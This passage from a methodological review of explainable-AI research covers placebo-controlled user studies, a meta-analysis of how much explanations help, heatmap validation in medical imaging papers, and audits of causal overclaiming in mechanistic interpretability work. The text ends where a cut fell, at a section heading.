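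Dinu and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran such an experiment with 796 participants. A placebo group saw random scores instead of an explanation and made the correct decision 54.8% of the time. Participants shown SHAP scores were correct 61.6% of the time. Those shown scores from lasso and ridge regression, two kinds of linear model that researchers often treat as interpretable by design, were correct 54.2% and 50.9% of the time. Without the placebo group, the experiment would have shown only that SHAP did best of the three, not that it beat random scores by about 7 percentage points while the linear models didn't beat them at all. A single experiment can't establish a ranking of the methods, but this one undermines the assumption that a simple model's weights will help whoever reads them.

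Satisfaction surveys can also miss the difference between useful and placebo explanations. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski and colleagues (2025) gave people useful explanations, placebo explanations or no explanations for chess puzzles. People given useful explanations scored significantly higher on the puzzles than those given placebos, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how much they thought the explanations explained. Surprisingly, the placebo wasn't significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so the ratings may have been too insensitive to detect differences.

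*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, notes that few explainability studies use placebos. It describes one that did, in which placebo explanations for decisions to remove online content made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators.

Some researchers now replace human participants with language models, which is cheaper. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write plain-language accounts of SHAP scores for a model that forecasts a household's electricity use. The same two language models then acted as the readers. In one test, they judged how far off a forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the SHAP scores and the forecasting model's error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had the written account, a difference small enough to be chance. Placebo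 text raised their stated confidence about as much as real explanations did. The experiments are carefully controlled, with 2,730 judgments across five tasks, but a survey should not count them as user studies because they contain no evidence about human readers.

### How much explanations help

Haag's meta-analysis covers 33 experiments from 27 articles. To average results from different tasks, it expresses them in standard deviations, which measure how widely participants' scores are spread. People with AI predictions and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people working alone. Nearly all of that benefit comes from the predictions, because people who also saw explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw predictions alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If participants' accuracy on some task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage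 points, explanations would add about one point.

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias using a standard tool for randomised trials. Raters look for problems such as an unclear procedure for assigning people to groups, or participants dropped from the analysis afterwards. In the comparison with AI predictions alone, the benefit of explanations grew as the risk increased:

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations (standard deviations) |
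|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The effect in the low-risk studies was not statistically significant, and when Haag excluded the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. This suggests that weak designs account for part of the apparent benefit, but the evidence is limited because only four of the 33 studies were rated high-risk. In the comparison with people working alone, the low-risk studies instead found the larger effect. A standard test showed no sign that journals had selectively published positive results.

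Haag included only tasks with right and wrong answers and excluded experiments in which participants had to predict what the model would do. The result is therefore about whether explanations improve decisions. It does not show whether explanations help people understand the model, as many papers claim they do.

Detecting an effect this small takes a large sample. By the usual formula, an experiment needs about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. For a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, it needs about 1,900 in each group. Haag's second comparison had 7,706 participants across 68 results, or roughly 113 per result. A typical study would therefore usually miss an effect of average size, and if it did find a significant effect, its estimate would probably be too large.

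Few researchers seem to have calculated in advance how many participants they needed. Peters and Carman found that 88% of the 220 papers they reviewed gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 did not report this calculation, called a power analysis. Only 5% of the papers described themselves as pilots or exploratory work, which might not need one. Even so, 68% stated their conclusions about "people" or "users" in general, often in sentences such as "users prefer more diverse local explanations". Papers with broader conclusions did not have larger samples.

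Under the strict coding rule, one unqualified sentence in an abstract was enough to put a paper in that group, even if the researchers qualified the claim elsewhere. The cultural make-up of a sample, as well as its size, may limit how far results generalise. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), Peters and Carman reviewed 206 papers and found that most had sampled only Western populations. They cite psychological research in which people from more collectivist cultures tended to explain behaviour by roles and circumstances, whereas Western participants referred more to beliefs and character. Nobody has yet tested whether this difference carries over to explanations of AI, so it is unclear how the sampling bias affects the results.

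The task matters at least as much as the participants. In Müller's review of 68 experiments with saliency maps, null results and even harmful effects were common. When people had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its answer, the maps usually helped only where the AI was wrong. When people had to classify the image themselves, the maps usually helped only where the AI was right. The choice of saliency method made surprisingly little difference. A study with one task and one mix of right and wrong predictions can't support an unqualified claim that a method "helps users".

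### Whether every paper needs a user study

The main objection to requiring user studies is that people reward explanations for being plausible. If reviewers demanded high participant ratings, researchers would have a reason to make explanations more convincing, whether or not they reflected the model. *The XAI alignment problem* (2023) develops this argument and holds that an explanation should look plausible when the model's decision is good and implausible when it is bad. Suppose a bird classifier correctly names a heron and the heatmap covers the beak, then it misnames a second bird and the heatmap covers a branch. A viewer would have reason to trust the first answer and doubt the second. A method optimised to please viewers would highlight the beak in both images and hide the error.

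This is a strong objection to asking people what they think of an explanation. It is weaker against measuring what they can do with one, as the chess experiment did, because a persuasive but empty explanation will not help anyone solve the puzzle. *The XAI alignment problem* itself accepts plausibility as an intermediate measure for a useful goal, such as verifying a decision or detecting bias. People's performance still can't establish that an explanation is faithful, so a paper that claims its explanations are both useful and faithful needs a test for each.

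Experiments with people have mostly shown that computed metrics are poor predictors of how useful a saliency map is. Müller reports that the scores typically diverge from the results of user studies, both for metrics of how well a map reflects the model and for metrics of how well it matches the regions people consider important. Doshi-Velez and Kim had recommended using such metrics in place of experiments with people mainly for types of model that such experiments had already validated.

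The more practical objection is that studies in real settings are slow and hard to arrange. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes work with an expert on peer review to help conference organisers match papers with suitable reviewers. To avoid these difficulties, the researchers began with stand-in users and a simplified task. Explanations from popular methods made participants more confident, and most of those who saw highlighted text found it helpful, but their decisions did not improve. Even this simplified study found a problem that participants' opinions alone would not have revealed.

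Suh and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that benchmark datasets also take a long time to build and contain human biases, yet machine learning researchers use them constantly. They compare an untested explanation method to a drug sold without clinical trials. The comparison is fair for tools that their makers present as decision aids. It fits less well when the intended reader is another researcher, who can check a claim about a model's internal components by intervening on the model. Suh and colleagues accept a similar exemption for scientific discovery, but assume that such papers are a small minority. That may no longer be true at the general machine learning conferences, where almost a fifth of explainability papers now concern mechanistic interpretability.

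Hullman proposes a weaker requirement than an experiment in every paper. Researchers who introduce a method should name a task it is meant to improve and describe how a person would use the explanation, in enough detail to show that this would improve performance. They could show part of this by analysis before recruiting participants. An experiment would be worth running only if the analysis showed that an ideal user would benefit, and it could then test whether real people do.

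## Applied papers that use explanation tools in medicine

In most papers that claim to explain a model, researchers train the model for a practical task, run an existing tool such as SHAP or a heatmap on it, and present the output. Reviewers have counted these papers most thoroughly in medicine, where researchers who check an explanation at all usually ask whether it looks sensible to a doctor.

### Cancer and dental imaging

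*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) provides the largest count. It covers 371 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that applied explanation methods to radiological images of cancer, such as CT scans and mammograms. The review excluded papers that mentioned explainability only superficially, so its figures describe researchers who took the subject fairly seriously.

Of the 371 papers, 193 (52%) reported some check of the explanations and 178 reported none. In 104 papers the check was mainly feedback from doctors or other users, who typically judged whether an explanation looked plausible. Another 74 combined several kinds of check, usually including expert feedback, so between 28% and 48% of the papers consulted experts. Eight papers compared the explanations with clinical or biological knowledge. Ten relied on quantitative measures, but Fotopoulos notes that these mostly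 scored the model's predictions rather than its explanations.

The 52% is close to the 56% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found at machine learning conferences, but it mostly counts tests of plausibility, while theirs counts stated tests of faithfulness. The cancer review gives no figure for faithfulness, but at most 84 of its papers (23%) used any quantitative measure, and many of those measured only accuracy.

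The share of papers with a check varied by type of scan:

| Imaging type | Papers | Any check of the explanations | Expert check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 46 | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Ultrasound | 63 | 72.2% | 61.1% |
| CT | 139 | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| MRI | 104 | 43.1% | 25.5% |

These percentages can't have been calculated from the totals beside them, since no whole number of papers out of 46 gives 76.9%. They probably come from a subset, but the gap is large enough that the pattern is likely real. The choice of tool may explain it. Mammography researchers mostly used heatmaps, which a radiologist can judge at a glance, while CT researchers more often used SHAP, which may score dozens of computed texture measurements. Fewer than a third of the papers that used SHAP asked experts about the result.

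Only 65 papers (17.5%) shared any code, even counting those that offered it on request. Without the code or the trained model, other researchers can't easily run the tests that the original team left out.

A stricter review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026), found no tests of faithfulness in the 61 studies it included. It searched six databases and Google Scholar, and two reviewers independently extracted the data. In 56 of the studies (92%), the researchers looked at whether the highlighted area made anatomical sense, but only six studies measured its overlap with a marked region. Experts reviewed the explanations in 28 studies, and one study measured whether clinicians trusted them. The finding of no faithfulness tests depends partly on how the review defines them, because it excludes two studies that it lists as evaluating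 explanations by ablation. Including both would raise the share to 3%.

In 2020, radiologists published a reporting checklist called CLAIM. One item asks medical researchers which explanation methods they used and how they validated them. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) pooled assessments of 421 studies, some of them older than the checklist, and found that at least half did not report this item. Partial reporting counted as reporting, so the rest could include studies that named their heatmap tool but did not test it.

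### A heatmap on the tumour

Grad-CAM is the most common heatmap tool in these papers. It uses a late layer of an image network, which represents the scan as a set of coarse grids, each responding to a different learned pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the score for a label such as "tumour" would rise if that pattern were stronger. It then adds the weighted grids together, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the scan. In a typical network, the grid is 7 by 7 and each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, but a cell's value can depend on pixels far outside that square.

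*XAI-BT-EdgeNet*, a paper on detecting brain tumours, shows Grad-CAM maps for five MRI scans, all of which the model classified correctly. In the first scan, the tumour and the red area are both at the lower right, which the paper describes as "confirming that the model's prediction is based on the actual tumor site". *Global–local feature fusion* applies a similar tool to a model that distinguishes three kinds of brain tumour from healthy scans. The paper suggests that the model bases its decisions on disease and not on background texture, because the heatmaps highlight the lesions.

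These heatmaps have several other possible explanations, one of which is that they would have highlighted the tumour whatever the model had learned. Li, Correia and Ung (2026), in *Multi-Channel Postoperative MRI and Deep Transfer Learning to Distinguish Glioblastoma Recurrence*, trained the same kind of network on four tasks, using 164 scans of patients treated for an aggressive brain cancer. The network was good at telling a returning tumour from the after-effects of treatment (AUC 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It was no better than chance at predicting death within 18 months (0.51) or a chemical change to the tumour's DNA that affects treatment (0.53). The heatmaps highlighted the tumour and the tissue around it even for the tasks at which the network did no better than chance. This may be partly because the researchers had cropped every scan around the tumour, which left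 little else to highlight.

A model may also use a tumour's position rather than its appearance. Pituitary tumours grow at the base of the brain, so a model could learn to label any abnormality there as pituitary, and the heatmap would look just as convincing. The model may instead rely on a cue unrelated to disease. *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification*, a review of research on colorectal cancer, mentions scanner, staining and background artefacts as possibilities. If most of the pituitary scans came from one hospital, the model could identify them by a slight difference in contrast across the whole image, and a heatmap is poorly suited to showing such a widespread cue. Finally, five correctly classified scans may not be typical of the rest.

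A radiologist can't tell from the heatmap which account is right, because it looks the same in each case. The easiest useful test is to edit the scans and run the model again. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical imaging studies, recommends covering the highlighted region, as in a deletion test. Two more edits would distinguish between the accounts. The table gives the expected effect on the "pituitary tumour" score for a model that has to tell these tumours from gliomas, which grow elsewhere in the brain.

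| What the model relies on | Tumour replaced with healthy-looking tissue | Surroundings replaced with those from a glioma scan | Tumour moved to another part of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tumour's appearance | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| The tumour's position | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| A scanner or background cue | Little change | Falls | Little change |

Covering the tumour can show that a model doesn't rely only on the background, but not whether it uses the tumour's appearance or its position. The researcher should also replace an area of the same size elsewhere in the scan as a control. For 100 test scans, the four edits require 400 extra predictions, which take minutes and need no new patients or doctors. If nobody has outlined the tumours, a rough box around each would do.

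Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment rather than treat their heatmaps as proof. Their network received seven types of image for each patient, and they retrained it after setting to zero the three types that measure blood flow and cell density. The AUC for recurrence fell from 0.935 to 0.864. This is good evidence that those images carry useful information about recurrence, though it doesn't show which part of the brain the original network used.

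### When accuracy is the main claim

Many of these researchers could fairly reply that their paper is not about interpretability. They built a classifier, measured its accuracy on scans it hadn't seen, and added some heatmaps as an illustration. Plenty of medical AI papers include no explanation, and it would be odd to judge a paper more harshly for adding heatmaps than for leaving them out. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found an explanation method in only 16 of 169 studies, and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found one in 18.8% of studies.

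*Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* argues that doctors don't have to understand every step of a network that outlines a structure on a scan, because they can see whether the outline is right. The guide asks for much more when a model offers a diagnosis or prognosis.

*Deep learning-based multiclass classification for the diagnosis of hand arthritis* is a good example of the defence working. The researchers developed their model on X-rays from three centres and measured its accuracy on X-rays from a fourth, so the accuracy result doesn't depend on the heatmaps. The heatmaps generally highlighted the relevant joints, but the researchers describe this as "qualitative supportive evidence" and not as definitive proof of how the model classifies X-rays.

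High accuracy doesn't make up for an unvalidated heatmap when a paper's conclusion depends on that heatmap. *Automatic joint inflammation estimation based on regression neural networks* used heatmaps to check that its model was measuring inflamed regions and not artefacts or other confounders. High accuracy on scans from the hospital that supplied the training data can't establish this, because both sets of scans may contain the same artefacts. Test data from another hospital would help, but only 2 of the 61 dental studies that Al-Hammad and colleagues reviewed had any.

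Other papers use heatmaps as additional evidence that the model performs well. *Multi-class classification of brain tumor using a ResNet101 backbone* treats heatmaps that precisely highlight the lesions as a sign that the model generalises across tumour types. In *Assessment of prostate cancer aggressiveness through the combined analysis of prostate MRI*, the researchers compared heatmaps with outlined lesions in 20 patients, found significant overlap in all of them, and concluded that this "further validates the model's effectiveness". Overlap is reasonable to measure, but Li and colleagues' network shows that a heatmap can highlight a tumour even when the model's predictions are no better than guesses.

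Papers also cannot use this defence when the explanation is itself the finding. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* uses SHAP scores to identify factors such as weight regain and snacking. These scores describe what one model used to make its predictions, and a factor can help predict remission without affecting it. Five clinicians from one institution rated the explanations on seven questions, with average scores between 3.6 and 4.6. The paper acknowledges these limits and calls the rankings "hypothesis-generating", but readers who see only the title will expect causes because it uses the word "determinants".

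### What happens when clinicians use the explanations

When researchers offer explanations as a tool for doctors, accuracy alone can't show that the explanations help. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* acknowledges that its researchers did not evaluate how clinicians understand or use its SHAP output. This gap is common in medicine and across the whole field. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that 18 of 62 studies (29%) involved clinicians in developing or evaluating the system.

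Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had 10 clinicians. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because they automatically gave that rating to any study with fewer than 10 clinicians.

Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and 23 of 34 studies reported better decisions. But the second figure includes studies in which the benefit may have come from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The reviewers count this study as positive, although the heatmap's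 contribution of 0.8 percentage points was not statistically significant. This fits Haag's finding, from experiments in many fields, that people gain far more from predictions than from explanations.

In the only study that tested a system live, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating patients. They did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was highly accurate.

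Higher trust is a benefit only if doctors still notice the model's mistakes. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the model got wrong, and only two of the six found that explanations helped. Both used explanations designed to discourage over-reliance. In another study, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases that researchers had chosen because the model was wrong.

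An earlier survey, *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* by Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, suggests that many clinician studies could not have detected such problems. It covered 42 studies published between 2018 and 2023. In 24, clinicians gave opinions about the explanations but made no decisions about patients' cases. Sixteen studies assessed the explanations without comparing them with anything, and 29 did no statistical testing. None registered its plan in advance, so readers can't tell whether the researchers chose their outcome measures after seeing the data. Half the studies reported a positive effect.

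## Causal wording and causal evidence in studies of model internals

Most researchers who study a model's internal components edit those components and rerun the model. A survey that recorded only whether each claim came with such an intervention would therefore make mechanistic interpretability look like the best-tested part of the field. It would miss cases where the experiment was sound but the paper claimed more than the experiment showed. Suppose a researcher switches off an attention head, one of the units that move information between words in a language model, and the model stops completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experiment shows that this edit disrupts the answer, but not that the head stores the fact, because the head might only pass it on.

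Auditors have to check whether a claim comes with an intervention and whether that intervention supports the claim's wording. Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims in a way that shows both. Interventions were common, but about half of the claims used wording that implies more than the method can show.

### Scoring a claim against its method

The 50 papers in the audit date from 2021 to 2026 and come from the main machine learning and language processing conferences, their workshops and preprints. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted the claims and used a written codebook to place each one on the causal ladder twice. The method rung is the highest rung that the paper's method can reach. The claim rung is the one that the wording implies. The claim–evidence gap is the difference:

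gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung)

A claim that is more cautious than its method allows scores 0 rather than −1, so caution in one claim can't offset overstatement in another.

| Rung | Methods the codebook puts here | Wording the codebook puts here |
|---|---|---|
| 1, association | Probes, attention weights, lists of inputs that activate an SAE feature | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
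| 2, intervention | Activation patching, ablation, steering, editing weights | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3, counterfactual | Causal scrubbing, tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "the circuit" |

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. Causal scrubbing tests whether a proposed mechanism fully accounts for a behaviour.

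Under this codebook, a claim based on a probe has a gap of 0 if it is worded "subject number is decodable from layer 6" and a gap of 2 if it is worded "layer 6 encodes subject number". A patching experiment reported as "the circuit for verb agreement" has a gap of 1. When a paper uses several methods, the coder compares each claim with the method that directly supports it.

Hedges don't lower the score, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues chose this rule to measure what a hurried reader, or a policymaker citing the abstract, could take away from a paper, rather than what its authors believed. The rule had little effect, since the coder noted an explicit hedge in only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap.

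The audit names only two of the 50 papers, both as examples of careful wording. In one, Chaudhary and Geiger evaluated sparse autoencoders by swapping features between inputs, and wrote that some features "mediate" knowledge. The causal verb fits because swapping features is an intervention. The other paper describes probes that monitor a deployed model, and mostly discusses how well the probes work without saying what the model represents.

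### What the audit found

Of the 186 claims, 150 rested on interventional methods and 36 on observation alone. Joshi and colleagues scored 185 of them for the gap statistics, leaving out one that came from a conceptual analysis.

| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 46.5% |
| 1 | 76 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 23 | 12.4% |

The wording of 99 claims (53.5%) was stronger than the method allows. The 95% interval is roughly 44% to 63%, accounting for the tendency of claims from the same paper to be alike.

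These totals also allow a rough comparison between the two kinds of method. Only an observational claim can have a gap of 2, so at least 23 of the 36 observational claims (64%) had a gap. At most 13 of the 76 claims with a gap of 1 were observational, so between 63 and 76 were interventional, or 42% to 51% of all interventional claims. By this measure, researchers who intervened overstated their results less often than those who only observed.

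Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average gap rate, at 64%, even though interventions are their main tool. Applied papers had the lowest, at 35%. They often use probes but tend to report only whether a monitor worked. These averages cover only 16 and 7 papers, respectively. Lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to explain the strong wording, because the rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere.

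None of the 186 claims was based on a rung 3 method, so every claim with rung 3 wording had a gap. These claims made up at least 86 of the 99 gaps. The headline rate therefore mostly reflects how often researchers write "encodes", "performs" or "the circuit", and it depends heavily on whether such words belong on rung 3.

### Where "encodes" belongs

The paper contradicts itself on this point. Its codebook puts "encodes" on rung 3, but its checklist for authors pairs "X encodes Y" with association. A researcher who follows the checklist could train a probe, write "layer 6 encodes subject number" and satisfy it, while the same sentence would get the largest possible gap under the codebook. The two also differ on interchange interventions, in which researchers swap part of a representation between two inputs. The codebook classifies these as interventional evidence, and the checklist classifies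 them as counterfactual.

The rest of the paper is consistent with the codebook on "encodes", since it doesn't use a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model represents a property. The line in the checklist may be a slip, but it matches how many people use the word. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from".

Moving "encodes" to rung 1 could plausibly lower the rate by ten percentage points. This is an estimate, because the published tables don't count claims by verb. In the tables, the typical two-rung gap is a probing result reported with "encodes". If all 23 claims with two-rung gaps used that word, moving it would remove their gaps and lower the rate to 76 of 185, or 41%. Some of the 23 probably use other verbs, such as "performs", and would keep their gaps. But some patching results are also reported with "encodes",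 and moving those would lower the rate further.

| Coding rule | Share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|
| Codebook as written | 53.5% |
| No gap where it rests only on "the" or a conventional verb (12 claims) | 47.0% |
| No gap for any of the 23 two-rung claims | 41.1% |
| Codebook as written, but the same language model in an automated rerun | 41.9% |

The codebook puts the phrase "the circuit" on rung 3 because it implies that no other circuit performs the task. But rung 3 of Pearl's ladder is about what would have happened in a particular case, not how many mechanisms there are. Joshi and colleagues themselves say, when discussing circuit discovery, that evidence for a circuit can be on the right rung and still fail to rule out alternatives, which they call an identification gap. Yet their scoring records this as a gap of one rung. They attribute most of the one-rung gaps to circuit papers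 that use definite articles and verbs such as "performs" and "moves", so the score partly measures whether researchers have ruled out other mechanisms.

### What the rate can support

Joshi and colleagues call their audit a pilot study. They chose papers to cover the main types of method, without formal stratification, so the rate describes these 50 papers and may not hold for the field. The interval of 44% to 63% doesn't account for how they chose the papers.

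Using a language model as the main coder adds more uncertainty. In the original coding, Claude Opus 4.5 worked interactively with human oversight. When the researchers gave the same model each claim with a fixed prompt, it found gaps in 41.9% of the claims. Six other language models given the same instructions found gaps in 34% to 66%, depending on the model.

The paper warns against citing the rate as evidence that findings in mechanistic interpretability are untrustworthy. In one of its examples, researchers said they had fully reverse-engineered an algorithm that a network had learned. Their wording goes beyond their method, but several groups have replicated their findings. A paper that uses "the circuit" in its abstract also gets the same score whether or not its discussion section mentions that other circuits may exist. The audit supports the more modest conclusion that many of these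 claims, perhaps 40% to 55%, use words that a reader could reasonably take to mean more than the experiments support.

### Whether papers state their assumptions

Even a causal claim backed by the right kind of evidence may depend on assumptions that the paper never mentions. Economists call a causal effect identified when the data and a stated set of assumptions allow only one value for it. For example, people with more schooling earn more, but they may also come from richer families. An economist who attributes the difference in pay to schooling has to say what rules out family background. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers who make causal claims about a model's components should also state their assumptions.

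They first examined ten prominent papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler causal model that responds to interventions in the same way). One person coded each paper and searched its main text.

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 by implication |
| Does the main text state identification assumptions? | None in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
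| Does the paper test whether its causal claim could be false? | None fully, 3 with a partial sensitivity analysis |
| Does it offer a validation metric in place of the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

A validation metric is a score such as faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when researchers disable everything outside the proposed circuit. The two papers that clearly distinguished such scores from identification were both critiques of existing methods.

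Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither coder found a dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them. Between 19 and 26 papers offered a validation metric in place of the assumptions, depending on the rule for resolving disagreements between the coders. Under the stricter rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patches have made researchers in that area more careful.

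The result of 0 out of 30 adds almost nothing to the smaller audit, because an abstract can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The evidence for missing sections comes from the ten papers whose main text someone searched. Those ten were not a random sample, and Lin and Liu say that their counts don't estimate prevalence. Even in a random sample of ten, finding no such section would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all papers having one.

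Whether a paper has a dedicated section on its assumptions is also a matter of format. Six of the ten papers discussed some of their assumptions elsewhere, and a reader may learn as much from a good paragraph as from a separate section. The figure of 19 to 26 has a similar weakness, since a paper can report a score in the abstract and discuss its assumptions later. The figure matters because some people read only the abstract, but it doesn't establish that the full papers left the assumptions out.

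### Why validation is not identification

Lin and Liu summarise their position as "Validation is not identification." Their argument is easiest to follow with a particular circuit. In 2023, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, performs indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that together make the model answer "Mary". Performance is usually measured by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

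1. The causal claim is that these heads are the mechanism by which the model picks the name.
2. The evidence is that patching the heads changes the logit difference.
3. Other accounts predict the same change. The patch might work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, or other heads might be able to do the same job.
4. The change therefore favours the claim only if something rules those accounts out.
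5. The size of the change can't rule them out, because they predict it too.
6. A paper that reports only the change has shown what the edit does, but not that these heads are the mechanism.

For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions that would close the gap. The examples and tests in this table are illustrations.

| Assumption | How it could fail | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
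| Circuit completeness: the chosen components account for every causal route | Other heads produce "Mary" when the chosen ones are disabled | Disable the chosen heads and see whether others take over |
| Pathway exclusivity: the patch doesn't activate a dormant route | The patch changes the answer through components that are idle on ordinary text | Check that those components also matter in unedited runs |
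| Metric sufficiency: the metric reflects the behaviour in question | "Mary" gains on "John", but the model's top answer is now "the" | Look at the model's whole output as well as the two names |

If steering with an SAE feature changes a model's behaviour, the feature has some causal effect, but the model may not use it as a unit. If ablating a neuron has no effect, the concept being studied may be absent or spread over many neurons.

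The argument is valid, and researchers have documented each of the failures it relies on, including patches that worked through dormant routes. Its weak point is the fifth step, which holds for a single score but not for a well-chosen set of experiments. Wang and colleagues disabled the main heads in their circuit and found backup heads that took over their function. This directly tests completeness, although the paper doesn't describe it that way. Lin and Liu record the paper as having no test of whether its claim could be false, which seems too harsh. Their argument shows that researchers need to rule out rival explanations, but not that they have to do so under a particular heading.

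Even a complete list of assumptions about pathways would not settle how to label what a researcher has patched. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* points out that causal methods can start only after someone has chosen the variables, and asks researchers to disclose how they chose their labels. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a feature that appears to track honesty. If the honest sentences in the data are also more formal than the dishonest ones, "formality" fits the results equally well, and patching the feature in those same sentences can't distinguish between the two labels.

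### How patching results depend on the rest of the model

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a head's measured contribution to the logit difference also depends on what the rest of the model is doing. A paper that reports a contribution of 2 points as if it depended only on the head is making an assumption that Lin and Liu don't list.

As Heimersheim and Nanda noted, restoring a head's clean activation in a corrupted run and corrupting it in a clean run can give different estimates of its effect. Write Y for the output in the clean run, Y′ for the output in the corrupted run, R for the corrupted run with the head restored, and C for the clean run with the head corrupted. The two estimates are then

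effect of restoring = R − Y′
effect of corrupting = Y − C

and the difference between them is the interaction,

interaction = (Y − C) − (R − Y′).

These invented numbers show the interaction in three simple cases.

| | The effects add up | Either the head or a backup is enough | The head and another are both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, Y | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted run, Y′ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
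| Corrupted run, head restored, R | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Clean run, head corrupted, C | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Effect of restoring | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Effect of corrupting | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Interaction | 0 | −4 | 4 |

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how far the corrupted prompt moves the model's activations and on how nonlinear the later layers are. In GPT-2 small, they ranked every attention head by each estimate. For subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996, so the choice of estimate barely affected the ranking. For indirect object identification, it was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when the prompt was changed more. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, it fell to 0.15. A list of the most important heads can therefore depend more on the experimenter's choice of edit than on the model.

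Each estimate gives 0 for a head that matters in one of the cases above, so neither is correct in every case. The effects of ablating heads one at a time also don't sum to the effect of ablating them together. Ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.7 points, while ablating only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by roughly 4.7. Claims about a single head are safest when the prompts are very similar or when both estimates agree.

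In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) cite both audits and examine a related assumption, that a head's measured effect stays the same after another head changes. Patching one head at a time generally can't test this. Suppose head A feeds head B, and their outputs are single numbers, a and b respectively. Both are 0 in the clean run, and whenever A changes, B recomputes b as 2a. The model's output could equal b, or it could equal b + a(b − 2a).

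| Experiment | a | b | Output under the first hypothesis | Output under the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1 and let B recompute | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 3 and leave A alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 1 and B to 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Patching one head at a time gives the same result under both hypotheses, however many values the researcher tries, because the extra term is then always zero. Patching both heads together distinguishes the hypotheses. The problem grows with the number of heads. Kadu and colleagues considered all hypotheses that are polynomials of degree three or less, with heads that feed one another linearly. Patching one head at a time leaves 30% of the dimensions of the space of these hypotheses undetermined for two heads, and 71% for five.

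Real models aren't exactly linear, so such differences are faint but detectable. The researchers ran 185 experiments on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two newer Qwen models. In 171 of them, the mean square of the kind of interaction that single patches tend to miss was more than ten times as large in the states reached by patching both sites.

They then tested the assumption on two connected groups of heads in the circuit for indirect object identification. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. A repeat on 24 new prompts met their preregistered criteria in all eight sentence patterns. They call the result exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The assumption still seems to hold well for this pair, though readers of the original circuit paper could not have known this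 until someone patched both heads.

### The engineering reply

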